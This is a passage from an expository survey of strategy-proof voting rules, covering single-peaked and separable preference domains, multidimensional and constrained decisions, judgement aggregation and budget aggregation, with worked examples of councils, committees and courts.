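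This result does not require an even number of voters, unlike the theorem of Chatterji and colleagues. But it does require two orderings that are the reverse of each other, which excludes single-peaked preferences on a branching tree, even though such a tree allows majority voting.

### Rules that use more than the peaks

On the semi-single-peaked domain of tax rates, every voter with peak 50 ranks 40 second. The rule for unique seconds therefore gives voter 1 her peak unless it is 50, in which case voter 2 chooses between 50 and 40. If voter 2's peak is 10, she may prefer either rate, so her peak does not determine the outcome. With single-peaked preferences, she would always choose 40.

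Chatterji and Zeng identify where such rules can arise. They look for two neighbouring points x and y on the tree that divide it into an x-side and a y-side. Three conditions must hold:

- Voters with peaks on the x-side have semi-single-peaked preferences with threshold y.
- Voters with peaks on the y-side like x best among the alternatives on the x-side.
- For some peak on the y-side, a voter may rank x and y either way.

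The rule then selects voter 1's peak if it is on the y-side. If both designated voters have peaks on the x-side, the outcome is the point nearest x in the smallest part of the tree that contains every voter's peak. If voter 1's peak is on the x-side and voter 2's is on the y-side, voter 2 chooses between x and y. In the tax example, x is 50 and y is 40.

Every semi-single-peaked domain that is not single-peaked on its tree has such a pair of points, and so does every semi-hybrid domain that is not hybrid. Therefore, if all strategy-proof rules on a non-dictatorial, unidimensional domain depend only on peaks, the domain must be single-peaked or hybrid on a line. The wider domains let a designer accommodate more kinds of voters, but they make it harder to find and compare all the rules. On a rich domain, Nehring and Puppe's theorem implies that every onto strategy-proof rule depends only on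 peaks.

### When voters can tell only small lies

A voter may be unable or unwilling to report an ordering that differs greatly from her true one. Local strategy-proofness therefore requires only that nobody can gain by reporting an ordering adjacent to her true one. On the circle, no two orderings are adjacent, so every rule is locally strategy-proof, including anonymous ones, even though only dictatorships are fully strategy-proof.

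On many familiar domains, the two requirements coincide for rules that respect unanimous first choices. They coincide if, for any two orderings and any pair of alternatives, a chain of swaps within the domain leads from one ordering to the other and reverses the pair at most once. Sato introduced this "no-restoration" condition, and the full single-peaked domain on a line satisfies it. Chatterji and Zeng report that if every alternative is also ranked first in some ordering of such a domain, and two of its orderings are exact reverses of each other, the domain is single-peaked or hybrid on a line.

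Panda and colleagues ask when even local strategy-proofness, together with respect for unanimous first choices, forces dictatorship. Consider all the orderings that one can reach from a given ordering by swaps without changing its peak. We will call this set a block. They prove that the domain must be swap-connected and that one further swap must lead from each block to at least two different new peaks. If either condition fails, they construct a non-dictatorial rule:

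- If the domain is not swap-connected, choose one group of orderings that swaps join together. Voter 1 gets her peak if her ordering is in this group, and otherwise voter 2 gets hers. Voter 1 cannot leave or enter the group with a small lie.
- If a block with peak a leads only to the peak b, voter 2 chooses between a and b whenever voter 1's ordering is in that block. Otherwise, voter 1 gets her peak. This is a local version of the rule for unique seconds.

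The single-peaked domain on a line fails the condition on blocks because the only way to leave an end point is through its neighbour. The unrestricted domain satisfies both conditions. Panda and colleagues prove that the conditions also guarantee dictatorship if every locally strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity depends only on peaks. This extra assumption is not needed under full strategy-proofness, but whether it is ever needed under local strategy-proofness remains open.

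Panda and colleagues' theorem also covers a conflict common in siting decisions. Suppose some residents along a road want a bus depot as close as possible to their ideal site, while others want it as far as possible from a site they dislike. The first group has single-peaked preferences, and the second has single-dipped preferences, which improve with distance from the worst point on either side. If every resident can have any single-peaked or single-dipped ordering, the domain satisfies both of the theorem's conditions, and with three or more possible sites only dictatorships are strategy-proof and onto.

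## Many issues that can be decided independently

A group may have several questions to settle at once, as when a club sets its fee and opening days, or a city chooses a building site and votes on a tax. Each question is a component with two or more possible answers, and an outcome consists of one answer per component. The group can design a separate rule for each component if every combination of answers is possible, but the rules constrain each other if some combinations are impossible.

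The reason is that a critical family never contains properties of different components if each listed property concerns only one component, such as "the fee is at most 40" or "the tax passes". Suppose a critical family contained properties of both the site and the tax. Removing any property from a critical family makes the rest compatible, so some outcome would have all the family's site properties and some outcome would have all its tax properties. Combining the site of the first outcome with the tax decision of the second would give a possible outcome that has every property in the family, which is a contradiction.

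The Intersection Property therefore restricts winning coalitions only within components. On a rich domain, a rule is strategy-proof and onto exactly when it consists of one strategy-proof and onto rule for each component. Conditional entailments also stay within components, so a problem with two or more components is never totally blocked, even if each component is. Such a problem has an anonymous rule for a given number of voters exactly when each component does.

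### What to ask about voters' preferences

Writing outcomes as combinations of answers changes nothing by itself. If residents may rank the six combinations of three sites and two tax decisions in any order, only dictatorships are strategy-proof and onto. Chatterji and Zeng (2019), in *Random mechanism design on multidimensional domains*, discuss three restrictions that give the components a role:

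- A preference is top-separable if the voter's favourite answer to each question is the best one for her whatever the answers to the other questions.
- It is separable if her whole ranking of the answers to each question stays the same whatever the other answers.
- It is multidimensional single-peaked if the answers to each question lie on a line or a tree and, whatever the other answers, she prefers any answer between her favourite and a third answer to that third answer.

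The second and third restrictions each imply the first, and for yes-or-no questions all three coincide.

Suppose a club member's ideal is a fee of 40 euros and six opening days a week. If her preference is separable and she prefers a fee of 50 to one of 30 when the club opens six days, she must also prefer 50 to 30 when it opens three. Under multidimensional single-peakedness, she may prefer 30 to 50 when it opens three days, because neither fee lies between 40 and the other. But if she would prefer a fee of 30 to one of 40 when the club opens three days, her preference violates all three conditions. A group can check for this problem by asking voters whether their favourite answer to one question would change if another decision went against them.

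### Yes-or-no questions

When all the questions have yes-or-no answers, the only critical families are the trivial ones, so any winning coalitions will work, and they may differ from question to question. Such rules are called voting by committees. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà and colleagues proved that no other onto rule is strategy-proof when voters may have any separable preference.

A council of nine could build a pool if five members want it and sell land only if seven do. It could open a library if six members, or all three from the affected district, are in favour. The council does not need to check whether these requirements are compatible. With ten voters and three questions, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 anonymous rules, compared with 220 for the ten-member committee that had to hire at least one of three applicants.

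Barberà and colleagues compare their result to the characterisation of Clarke–Groves schemes, which use payments to give everybody a reason to be honest. Each result describes all the schemes that nobody can manipulate on an important domain.

### Questions with ordered answers

When the answers to each question lie on a line, a voting rule can decide each question with its own version of Moulin's rule. Stacchetti and colleagues proved that every onto, strategy-proof rule on the multidimensional single-peaked domain has this form, called a generalised median voter scheme. The phantoms for each question can be chosen independently of those for the others.

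Suppose our five-member club takes the median for the fee but is more cautious about opening days, and requires four members to support any given number of days:

| Member | Ideal fee | Ideal opening days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 |
| 4 | 70 | 4 |
| 5 | 90 | 6 |
| Outcome | 30 | 4 |

For the days, this means placing three phantoms at one day and one at seven. The outcome is no voter's peak, and with several questions there may even be another outcome that every voter prefers.

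Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, determine the largest domain on which a given generalized median voter scheme remains strategy-proof. How far this domain extends beyond single-peaked preferences depends on how the scheme distributes power among the voters. On a single line, for example, the median with all phantoms at one threshold remains strategy-proof under semi-single-peaked preferences, as we saw, while the ordinary median does not.

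### Three sites and a tax

Suppose a city must decide whether to build a swimming hall at the harbour, in the park or by the station, and whether to raise a tax to pay for it. Residents may rank the three sites in any order, and their preferences are separable. Separability leaves 60 of the 720 possible orderings of the six outcomes.

To apply Nehring and Puppe's theorem, we use the properties "is at the harbour", "is in the park", "is by the station", "the tax passes" and their negations. One outcome then lies between two others if at least one of them has the same site and at least one has the same tax decision. The generalised single-peaked orderings are exactly the top-separable ones, and the 60 separable orderings form a rich domain among them. One voter must decide the site, because the sites on their own have the same critical families as three alternatives with unrestricted preferences.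 For the tax, any winning coalitions are possible.

Suppose a city council of five lets member 1 choose the site and decides the tax by majority:

| Member | Favourite site | Raise the tax? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | harbour | no |
| 2 | station | yes |
| 3 | station | yes |
| 4 | park | yes |
| 5 | station | no |

The city builds at the harbour, although three members want the station, and it raises the tax. Member 1 decides the location but needs no special power over the tax, and loses that vote here. If the city had another question with three or more unordered answers, such as which firm should run the hall, a different member could decide it. A rule under which each component has its own dictator is called a generalised dictatorship.

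Le Breton and Sen (1999) proved a similar result in a different way in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*. They showed that, on a rich domain of separable preferences, every strategy-proof rule is decomposable, meaning that the outcome on each question depends only on how voters rank the answers to that question. Their richness condition differs from R1 and R2. Each answer must be some voter's possible favourite. In addition, for every question and every combination of admissible rankings of the answers to the separate questions, the domain must contain two orderings consistent with those rankings. In one, that question matters more than all the others together, and in the other, it matters only when two outcomes agree on everything else.

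Suppose a resident cares about the site above all, and two of her possible orderings rank the sites alike but differ on the tax. If switching her report from one to the other changed the hall's site, she would always report the one that brings the better site, even when the other is her true ordering. Strategy-proofness rules this out, so her opinion on the tax cannot affect the site. Le Breton and Sen's theorem extends this to residents who weigh the questions differently. The rule for choosing the site must then be strategy-proof on its own, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it has a dictator.

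The city has some ways to avoid this. If the sites lie along one road and residents prefer shorter distances, it can choose the median of their preferred sites. If it first narrows the choice to two sites, a majority vote works, but whoever draws up the shortlist gains power.

Honest voting on the tax is also guaranteed only if preferences are separable. Suppose member 4 would support the tax only for a hall in the park and prefers the harbour without the tax to the harbour with it. Her honest vote gives the tax its majority, so she gains by voting no. If many residents think this way, the city has to treat site and tax as one question with six answers. A single voter may then have to decide both, although an unrelated vote on a library could still be decided by majority. Le Breton and Sen also study voters whose preferences are separable only between groups of questions, where the groups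 may differ from voter to voter.

With three sites and three ways of paying for the hall, a generalised dictatorship in which one voter chooses the site and another the method of payment is strategy-proof if all top-separable orderings are admissible. Le Breton and Sen show that any larger domain leaves only full dictatorships.

These results assume rankings without ties. Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, allow ties and find that the strategy-proof rules combine an extended form of voting by committees with sequential dictatorship. In a sequential dictatorship, voters take turns, and each narrows the choice to her favourites among the remaining alternatives.

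### When several pairs must swap at once

Like Le Breton and Sen, Chatterji and Zeng asked what follows from a varied set of preferences. They also asked the converse question of which preferences voters must have if a good rule exists. Researchers studying swap-connected domains answer such questions by moving from one ordering to another through swaps of two consecutive alternatives, but these swaps may not be available on a domain of separable preferences.

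Write H, S and P for the three sites without the tax and H⁺, S⁺ and P⁺ for the same sites with it. Take the separable ordering

H⁺ ≻ S⁺ ≻ H ≻ S ≻ P⁺ ≻ P.

If this resident comes to prefer the station to the harbour, her ordering becomes

S⁺ ≻ H⁺ ≻ S ≻ H ≻ P⁺ ≻ P.

Two pairs have changed places. If only the first pair had swapped, the ordering would favour the station when there is a tax and the harbour when there is not, so it would not be separable. In general, the number of pairs that must swap together is the number of ways to answer all the other questions. With two more yes-or-no questions, it would be eight.

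Chatterji and Zeng therefore allow two kinds of step. One is the ordinary swap of a single pair. The other, which they call adjacency⁺, leads from one separable ordering to another by exchanging two answers to one question in all combinations at once. A domain of top-separable preferences is connected⁺ if it meets two conditions:

1. Any two orderings with the same peak are connected by steps that never change the peak.
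2. If two orderings with different peaks both rank an outcome x above an outcome y, some chain of steps between them keeps x above y throughout. If their peaks differ on only one question, the chain also leaves the voter's favourite answers to all other questions unchanged.

The domains of all separable, all top-separable and all multidimensional single-peaked preferences meet both conditions. The domain of lexicographic preferences is an exception. In this domain, a voter ranks the questions by importance and compares two outcomes by the most important question on which they differ. With three sites and a tax, no single swap leads from one such ordering to another, and the parallel swaps never change which question is most important. Nehring and Puppe's theorem still covers this domain, because it satisfies R1 and R2.

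On a connected⁺ domain, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous first choices depends only on peaks. Chatterji and Zeng proved this even for rules that use chance.

### Lotteries for several questions

A random rule assigns a lottery over the outcomes to each combination of reports. Chatterji and Zeng call it strategy-proof if, for every number k, a voter who reports honestly is at least as likely to get one of her k best outcomes as she would be with any lie. No lie can then raise her expected utility, for any utilities consistent with her ranking.

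The simplest such rule is a random dictatorship, which draws one voter and adopts her peak. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with unrestricted preferences, no other random rule is strategy-proof and respects unanimity. A generalised random dictatorship draws a voter for each question. It selects the list of voters (i₁, …, iₘ) with probability γ(i₁, …, iₘ), and voter iₛ decides question s.

If two residents' peaks are "harbour with the tax" and "station without the tax", an ordinary random dictatorship can select only these two outcomes. If the city instead tosses a separate fair coin for each question to choose whose answer to use, each of the four combinations of answers has a one-quarter chance.

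Chatterji and Zeng prove that, if every outcome is a possible peak, all these lotteries are strategy-proof exactly when all preferences are top-separable. With such preferences, a voter who may settle the site wants to name her favourite site whatever happens with the tax. Conversely, suppose a voter's peak is the harbour with the tax, but she prefers the station to the harbour if there is no tax. When she settles the site and another voter rejects the tax, she gains by naming the station. On a connected⁺ domain that contains all lexicographic preferences, if each question has at least three answers, generalised random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof random rules that respect unanimity.

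Such lotteries can treat all voters equally, but they may give an obvious compromise no chance. Suppose half the residents want the harbour with the tax, half want the station with the tax, and everybody's second choice is the park with the tax. No voter would name the park, so it is never chosen. Chatterji and Zeng's compromise property requires such an outcome to have a positive chance. The property applies to some fixed division of the voters into two groups as equal in size as possible, when each group is unanimous, their peaks differ on one question, and both groups have the same second choice, which differs from the peaks only on that question.

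Their main theorem concerns connected⁺ domains in which every outcome is a possible peak. On such a domain, there is a strategy-proof random rule that respects unanimity and has the compromise property if and only if all preferences are multidimensional single-peaked.

The swimming hall shows why compromise is impossible when the sites are unordered. Suppose two residents both want the tax, but one favours the harbour and the other the station. The first has the ordering given earlier, with the station in second place. A parallel swap moves the station to the top and leaves the park where it was. Strategy-proofness implies that the swap cannot change the park's chance. After the swap, both residents have the same peak, so the park's chance is zero, and it must have been zero before. Since the lottery depends only on peaks, the park also has no chance when both residents rank it second. If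 the park lay between the other two sites on a line and preferences were single-peaked, nobody could rank the harbour first and the station second, so this argument would not apply.

When the options lie on a line, the city can give compromises a positive probability by drawing a target at random and using it as the threshold in the projection rule. For example, suppose the fee for the hall can be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 euros, and each is equally likely to be the target. If the peaks are 20 and 40, the outcome is 20 with probability two fifths, 30 with probability one fifth and 40 with probability two fifths. With several questions, the target consists of one answer to each, and the city applies the projection rule to every question separately.

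Chatterji and Zeng's second theorem covers deterministic rules and characterises the same preferences, with anonymity in place of the compromise property. A connected⁺ domain in which every outcome is a possible peak has an anonymous, strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity if and only if the domain is multidimensional single-peaked. Unlike the theorem on semi-single-peaked domains, this one does not require an even number of voters or assume that the rule depends only on voters' peaks, because connectedness⁺ is a much stronger condition on the domain. If the domain also contains two orderings that are reverses of each other, the answers to each question must lie on a line rather than a branching tree.

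One of Chatterji and Zeng's examples shows that these theorems need the condition on chains of steps. Voters choose a level of 0, 1 or 2 and answer two yes-or-no questions. The domain contains all the multidimensional single-peaked preferences and one additional ordering with the peak (0, no, no), which ranks level 2 above level 1 only when both other answers are yes. No chain from this ordering to one with the peak (2, yes, yes) keeps (2, yes, yes) above (1, yes, yes). The enlarged domain is not multidimensional single-peaked, yet the projection rule still works for every target except (1, yes, yes) and (2, yes, yes).

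### Separate votes without separable preferences

Separability is a strong assumption. Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, point out that a club member may prefer one new recruit to none and still not want to admit all the candidates. They therefore looked for all the domains on which a group can settle each question on its own without inviting lies. Such a decomposable domain must meet two requirements:

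1. Every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity splits into strategy-proof rules for the separate questions.
2. Any strategy-proof rules for the separate questions that respect unanimity combine into a strategy-proof rule.

The unrestricted domain meets the first requirement because a single dictator decides every question. It fails the second because two dictators, each deciding a different question, would sometimes have reason to lie.

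If preferences are not separable, a voter's ranking of the answers to one question can depend on the answers to the others. The club member with the ideal of 40 euros and six days may prefer a fee of 50 euros to one of 30 when the club opens six days, but 30 to 50 when it opens three. Chatterji and Zeng use the ranking the voter has when all other questions are answered as she likes best. For this member, that is her ranking of fees when the club opens six days, which puts 50 above 30. They don't count both rankings because admitting too many rankings for a question leaves only dictatorships on it.

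They illustrate the resulting domains with the railway region from the previous section, where a metro directly connects stations 3 to 6. The region now plans two facilities: a sports complex at station 2, 3, 5 or 6, and a shopping mall at station 1 or 8. Consider a resident who most wants the complex at 2 and the mall at 1. Her preference is multidimensional hybrid if

- she prefers the complex at 2 to any other site for it, and the mall at 1 to the mall at 8, wherever the other facility goes; and
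- she prefers the complex at 3 to the complex at 5 or 6, wherever the mall goes.

She may rank 5 and 6 in either order, and the order may depend on where the mall is. If the mall is at 8, she may want the complex at 6 so that she can combine the trips, but if the mall is at 1, she prefers the complex at 5. This preference is neither separable nor single-peaked on each component.

Such preferences arise naturally if a planner knows which rankings of sites are possible for each facility but not how residents weigh the facilities together. Chatterji and Zeng assume only that a resident prefers one plan to another if, for every facility on which the plans differ, every possible ranking with her favourite site at the top places the first plan's site above the second's. They call this assumption semi-separability.

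The region can decide about the mall by majority. For the complex, one resident, say resident 1, must get her way whenever every resident's favourite site for it is 3, 5 or 6. Other residents can have some influence when at least one favourite lies outside this zone. Suppose three residents have the peaks (2, 1), (5, 8) and (6, 8), with the site for the complex listed first. Under the hybrid rule described earlier, the complex goes to 3, because resident 1 wants it at 2 and somebody else wants it at 3 or beyond. The mall goes to 8 by two votes to one.

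In general, each component may have a free zone. If none does, preferences are multidimensional single-peaked, and each component can have any of Moulin's onto rules. If the free zone covers all the answers in every component with three or more, the domain can include all top-separable preferences, and each of those components has a dictator. The city with three sites and a tax is an example of the second case, since a yes-or-no question never has a free zone.

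Chatterji and Zeng prove that, on sufficiently rich domains, multidimensional hybrid preferences are necessary as well as sufficient for decomposability. Their richness condition is a version of connectedness⁺ that does not assume top-separability. It also requires every outcome to be a possible peak and the domain to contain two separable orderings that are exact reverses of each other. The last requirement excludes some decomposable problems, such as choosing a clinic site on a branching road network together with a yes-or-no tax when residents have single-peaked preferences over the sites. Nehring and Puppe's theorem covers that case, and an odd number of voters can settle both the site and the tax by majority.

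## Many issues linked by constraints

When some combinations of answers are impossible, a group can no longer design the rule for each question separately. How much freedom it loses depends on the critical families that the constraint creates, not on how many outcomes it excludes. For example, suppose the member states of a union decide which of defence, foreign policy and the budget to make joint. Without a constraint, there are eight possible outcomes.

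| A joint defence policy requires | Outcomes excluded | Non-trivial critical families | Does majority voting on each policy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a joint foreign policy | 2 | {defence in, foreign out} | yes |
| a joint foreign policy and a joint budget | 3 | {defence in, foreign out}, {defence in, budget out} | yes |
| a joint foreign policy or a joint budget | 1 | {defence in, foreign out, budget out} | no |

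The third constraint excludes the fewest outcomes and is the only one that rules out majority voting.

### Constraints that exclude pairs of answers

The first two constraints only exclude pairs of answers, as do constraints of the form "not both" and "at least one of these two". As we saw, any number of such constraints leaves a median space, in which an odd number of voters can decide every question by majority.

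When defence requires foreign policy, other quotas are possible too, as long as foreign policy does not need more votes than defence. With 27 states, 378 of the 729 pairs of quotas for these two policies meet this condition, and the quota for the budget can be anything.

Under the third constraint, let m(D), m(F) and m(B) be the votes needed to make defence, foreign policy and the budget joint. The inequality for the critical family is

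m(F) + m(B) ≤ m(D) + 1.

Requiring 14 votes for each of the three policies violates it. Requiring 21 votes for defence and 11 for each of the other two satisfies it. Every state that wants a joint defence policy also wants at least one of the others, so if defence gets 21 votes, the other two get at least 21 between them. They cannot both fail, because they would then have at most 10 votes each, or 20 in total.

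### Limits on the number of hires

A committee that chooses among K applicants may have to hire at least k of them and at most k′. As we saw, the lower limit makes every set of K − k + 1 rejections critical. Similarly, Nehring and Puppe show that the upper limit makes every set of k′ + 1 hires critical. If every applicant needs the same number m of votes and there are n members, the conditions are

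- (K − k + 1)(m − 1) < n for the lower limit, and
- (k′ + 1)(n − m) < n for the upper limit.

For twelve members and ten applicants, this gives:

| Limits | Critical families | Votes each applicant can need |
|---|---|---|
| none | only trivial ones | 1 to 12 |
| at least three hires | any eight rejections | 1 or 2 |
| at most three hires | any four hires | 10, 11 or 12 |
| at least one and at most three hires | any ten rejections, any four hires | only dictatorship is possible |

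Counting votes confirms the third row. Each member wants at most three applicants, so there are at most 36 votes. Four applicants with ten votes each would need 40. If nine votes were enough, four applicants could each get nine.

With both limits and at least three applicants, any two rejections belong to a common critical family, and so do any two hires. The chain of entailments we used for one or two hires out of three therefore works for any three applicants, so the space is totally blocked. If the committee must hire exactly one applicant, the outcomes are the applicants, and the result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

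A committee can sometimes avoid dictatorship by defining the posts differently. Suppose it must fill three posts from six applicants. If the posts are interchangeable, there are 20 outcomes, and the only strategy-proof and onto voting rules are dictatorships. If each post has its own two applicants, the committee faces three independent questions and can decide each by majority. But it can then no longer hire two applicants who compete for the same post, even if every member wants both.

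A constraint on some applicants can also affect the rest. We saw that if A and B are relatives, at most one of whom may be hired, and the committee must hire somebody, a single vote must be enough to hire C. The same is true of any number of other applicants. Because A and B cannot both be hired, m(A) + m(B) is at least n + 1, so they contribute at least n − 1 to the inequality for rejecting everybody. The total must stay below n, so the others must contribute zero, which means each has a quota of one. If the committee may hire nobody, this inequality no longer applies and the unrelated applicants can have any quotas. If the restricted group has three or more members, as with the siblings discussed earlier, a local dictator is unavoidable.

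### At least as many women as men

Suppose f women and g men apply for jobs, and a regulation requires the committee to hire at least as many women as men. The committee then cannot hire j men and reject f − j + 1 women, because only j − 1 women would be left to hire. These combinations, for every j from 1 to the smaller of g and f + 1, are the non-trivial critical families.

If every woman needs w votes and every man needs v, the inequalities are

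j(n − v) + (f − j + 1)(w − 1) < n.

The left side is linear in j, so the committee only has to check the smallest and the largest j. For j = 1, the inequality becomes f(w − 1) < v. If men outnumber women, the largest j is f + 1, and the inequality becomes (f + 1)(n − v) < n. Each man then needs more than f/(f + 1) of the votes, even if a single vote is enough to hire a woman.

For ten members, two women and three men, the possible quotas are:

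| Votes needed to hire a man | Votes needed to hire a woman |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 to 4 |
| 8 | 1 to 4 |
| 9 | 1 to 5 |
| 10 | 1 to 5 |

That makes 18 rules, compared with 100 without the regulation. A quota of six for men would fail because each of the ten members may want two men. Together they could cast 20 votes for men, enough to give all three men six votes each, and there are only two women to match them.

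Nehring and Puppe describe the rules by two extremes. At one, a man needs f/(f + 1) of the votes and a woman needs 1/(f + 1). At the other, a man needs all the votes and a woman needs 1/f. The rules that make it as hard to hire women as the regulation allows lie on the line between these extremes. Lower quotas for women also satisfy the inequalities. If men do not outnumber women, the men's quota can be lower as well. For example, with two women and two men, six votes out of ten can be enough to hire a man, provided a woman needs only one or two.

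### Propositions that depend on each other

Constraints can also come from logic. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid (p), whether the defendant broke it (q), and whether the defendant is liable (c). By law, c is true exactly when p and q are both true.

| | Valid? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
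| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. This is known as the discursive dilemma. The theory of judgement aggregation grew out of such cases and studies how a group can combine its members' views on connected statements.

The critical families are {c, not p}, {c, not q} and {p, q, not c}. For n judges, the first two require that neither p nor q needs more votes than c:

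m(p) ≤ m(c) and m(q) ≤ m(c).

The third gives

(n − m(p)) + (n − m(q)) ≤ n − m(c).

By the first two conditions, each term on the left is at least as large as the right side. Twice n − m(c) is therefore at most n − m(c), so n − m(c) is zero. Then both terms on the left are zero too, and all three quotas equal n. Under the only anonymous rule, the group accepts a proposition only if every judge does, as Nehring and Puppe also found. The same calculation works for three or more premises. If the conclusion is "p or q" instead, yes and no swap roles, and the group must accept each proposition if at least one judge does.

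Rules that treat the judges unequally offer little more. Let W be a winning coalition for p. Since all the judges together win for q, the Intersection Property requires W to share a member with every coalition that wins for "not c", so W also wins for c. The same argument applies to coalitions that win for q. Conversely, c entails p and q, so any coalition that wins for c wins for both. All three propositions therefore have the same winning coalitions. If V and W are two of them, V wins for p and W wins for q, so the judges in both win for c by the same property. Hence there is a smallest winning coalition. The court accepts a proposition exactly when every member of that coalition does, so the other judges have no influence.

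The court could try to avoid this result by voting only on p and q and deriving c. There are four possible outcomes: both premises hold, only p holds, only q holds, or neither does. If the judges' preferences over these are separable, any quotas for p and q are strategy-proof, which gives nine anonymous rules for three judges. Separability allows eight orderings. Treating liability as an issue of its own allows only two more:

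- only p ≻ neither ≻ only q ≻ both
- only q ≻ neither ≻ only p ≻ both

These are the preferences of judges who accept one premise but care most that the defendant is not held liable. Suppose judge 2 has the first ordering. If the court decides each premise by majority and everyone votes honestly, it accepts both and finds the defendant liable, which is her worst outcome. If she votes to reject both premises, the court accepts only q, which she prefers. Voting on the premises is therefore strategy-proof only if such preferences are ruled out. Allowing them reduces the nine rules to one.

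Because Nehring and Puppe extend their results from choosing outcomes to combining judgements, the result about p, q and c applies to groups that want consistent judgements, even if nobody in them would lie. It is a result about honesty only if we also assume that each judge wants the court's answers to be close to her own.

Dietrich and List's quota rules, discussed earlier, give a court more options if it is allowed to leave questions open. By their inequality, nine judges can require seven votes for every statement and for every negation without contradicting themselves. But if seven judges accept p and seven accept q, only five might accept both. The court would then accept both premises but leave liability open, even though liability follows from them.

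### Dividing a budget

Suppose a council divides a fixed budget M among K projects and a reserve. If project k gets xₖ, the reserve gets the rest, and a member's benefit is

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + u_K(x_K) + u₀(M − x₁ − … − x_K).

Each function is increasing and concave, so more money is always better but each extra euro adds no more than the one before. Nehring and Puppe's two cases differ in the value of the reserve.

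In the quasi-linear case, every euro in the reserve is worth the same, so each project has its own line, and the budget excludes combinations of high amounts. A critical family such as "at least 30 for project 1, at least 40 for project 2 and at least 50 for project 3" contains at most one property for each project. The council can therefore give each project the highest amount that at least m of its n members support, provided that

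K(n − m) < n.

With ten members and three projects, m must be at least seven. At most three members then oppose each of the three amounts, so at least one of the ten supports all three. Her ideal is affordable, so the outcome is too.

This argument assumes that each member's ideal amounts fit into the budget together. Nehring and Puppe state the result for all quasi-linear preferences, but it does not hold without this condition. Suppose the budget covers only one unit of spending, so the council must choose project 1, project 2 or the reserve. A member may value the unit at 4 in project 1, 3 in project 2 and 1 in the reserve. The reserve lies between the two projects on the grid, but she ranks it last. With other values, members can have any of the six possible orderings, so only dictatorships remain.

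In the second case, the reserve also has diminishing value. Suppose a council divides 20,000 euros in steps of 10,000. One member values the first and second steps at 9 and 8 for project 1, at 3 and 2 for project 2, and at 5 and 1 for the reserve:

| Project 1 | Project 2 | Reserve | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8 |
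| 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 6 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 5 |

If project 1 gets 10,000 euros, she would rather keep the remaining 10,000 than spend it on project 2, but if project 1 gets nothing, she would rather spend 10,000 on project 2 than keep everything. Her opinion about project 2 depends on how much project 1 gets, so the grid no longer fits her preferences. The property space needs a third line for the reserve, and the amounts on the three lines must add up to the budget.

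As we saw, only dictatorships are possible in this case, and Nehring and Puppe's result on how a dictatorship over some options extends to others helps to explain why. None of the three divisions that give project 1 at least 10,000 euros lies between the other two, so members may rank these three in any order, and one member must decide among them. The division that splits the money between project 2 and the reserve has two neighbours in this group, so the dictatorship extends to it. The remaining two divisions then each have two neighbours in the enlarged group, so the same member decides among all the divisions.

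### Voters who count every euro alike

Narrower preferences make budget division much easier. If there are only two items, a single number describes the division and Moulin's medians apply. *Budget-proposal aggregation*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a country where 49 per cent of citizens want to spend everything in the north and 51 per cent in the south. The median gives the south the whole budget, while the evenly spaced phantoms described earlier give it 51 per cent.

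With more than two projects, separate medians may not add up to the budget. If three voters want to divide 100,000 euros as (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), in thousands, the median for every project is 50, and the medians add up to 150. Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Vaughan (2021), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solve this with phantoms that move. With n voters, all projects share the same n + 1 phantoms, which start at zero and rise until the medians add up to exactly the budget. In one version for three voters, the phantoms are at 0, t, 2t and 3t. Here they stop at 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 50, and each project gets 33.3.

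These rules are strategy-proof if each voter wants to minimise the sum, over all projects, of the differences between the outcome and her ideal. Suppose a voter lies while the phantoms stay fixed. As with Moulin's rules, each median either stays put or moves further from her ideal. Let D be the total of these movements. Her distance from the outcome grows by D, and total spending changes by at most D. The phantoms then move to restore the budget, which shifts all medians in the same direction, by at most D in total. This reduces her distance by at most D, so the lie cannot bring the outcome closer to her ideal.

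For instance, if the first voter's ideal is (50, 50, 0) but she reports (100, 0, 0), the outcome changes from 33.3 for each project to (40, 20, 40), and the distance from her ideal rises from 66.7 to 80. But if she cares four times as much about each euro missing from project 1 as from project 2, and gets nothing from project 3, her loss falls from 83.3 to 70, so she gains by lying. The proof works only if a euro gained on one project is worth exactly as much as a euro lost on another.

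The impossibility for general concave preferences does not apply when voters care only about distance, because condition R1 fails. R1 requires that, for each ideal and each of its neighbours, some voter with that ideal ranks that neighbour strictly second. But when only distance matters, a voter's ideal determines her whole preference, and she is indifferent between all the ways of moving a small amount from one project to the others.

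### When a voter's ideal is impossible

The quota rules for hiring assume that every member's ideal is a possible outcome, and they can be manipulated when it isn't. Suppose a committee of ten must hire at least one of A, B and C, and requires four votes for each. One member would prefer to hire nobody. She dislikes A least, so her best possible outcome is to hire A alone. Of the other nine, three want only A and six want only B. If she votes for A, A reaches four votes and the committee hires both A and B. If she votes for B, it hires only B. She prefers one appointment to two, so she votes for B even though she would rather hire A.

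Logical constraints do not cause this problem. A consistent judge who accepts both p and q will not deny "p and q", so her ideal satisfies the constraint.

The 1997 results of Barberà, Massó and Neme, discussed earlier, also assume that all ideals are feasible. Nehring and Puppe show that their own framework covers this case, because when ideals are feasible one can remove the impossible outcomes from the property space and keep the betweenness among the rest. Barberà and colleagues made the same assumption in 1998 for amounts that vary continuously, and called it a limitation of their analysis. The assumption let them study the effect of a constraint while still requiring the rule to respect unanimous first choices. They found non-dictatorial rules for essentially all the feasible sets they considered.

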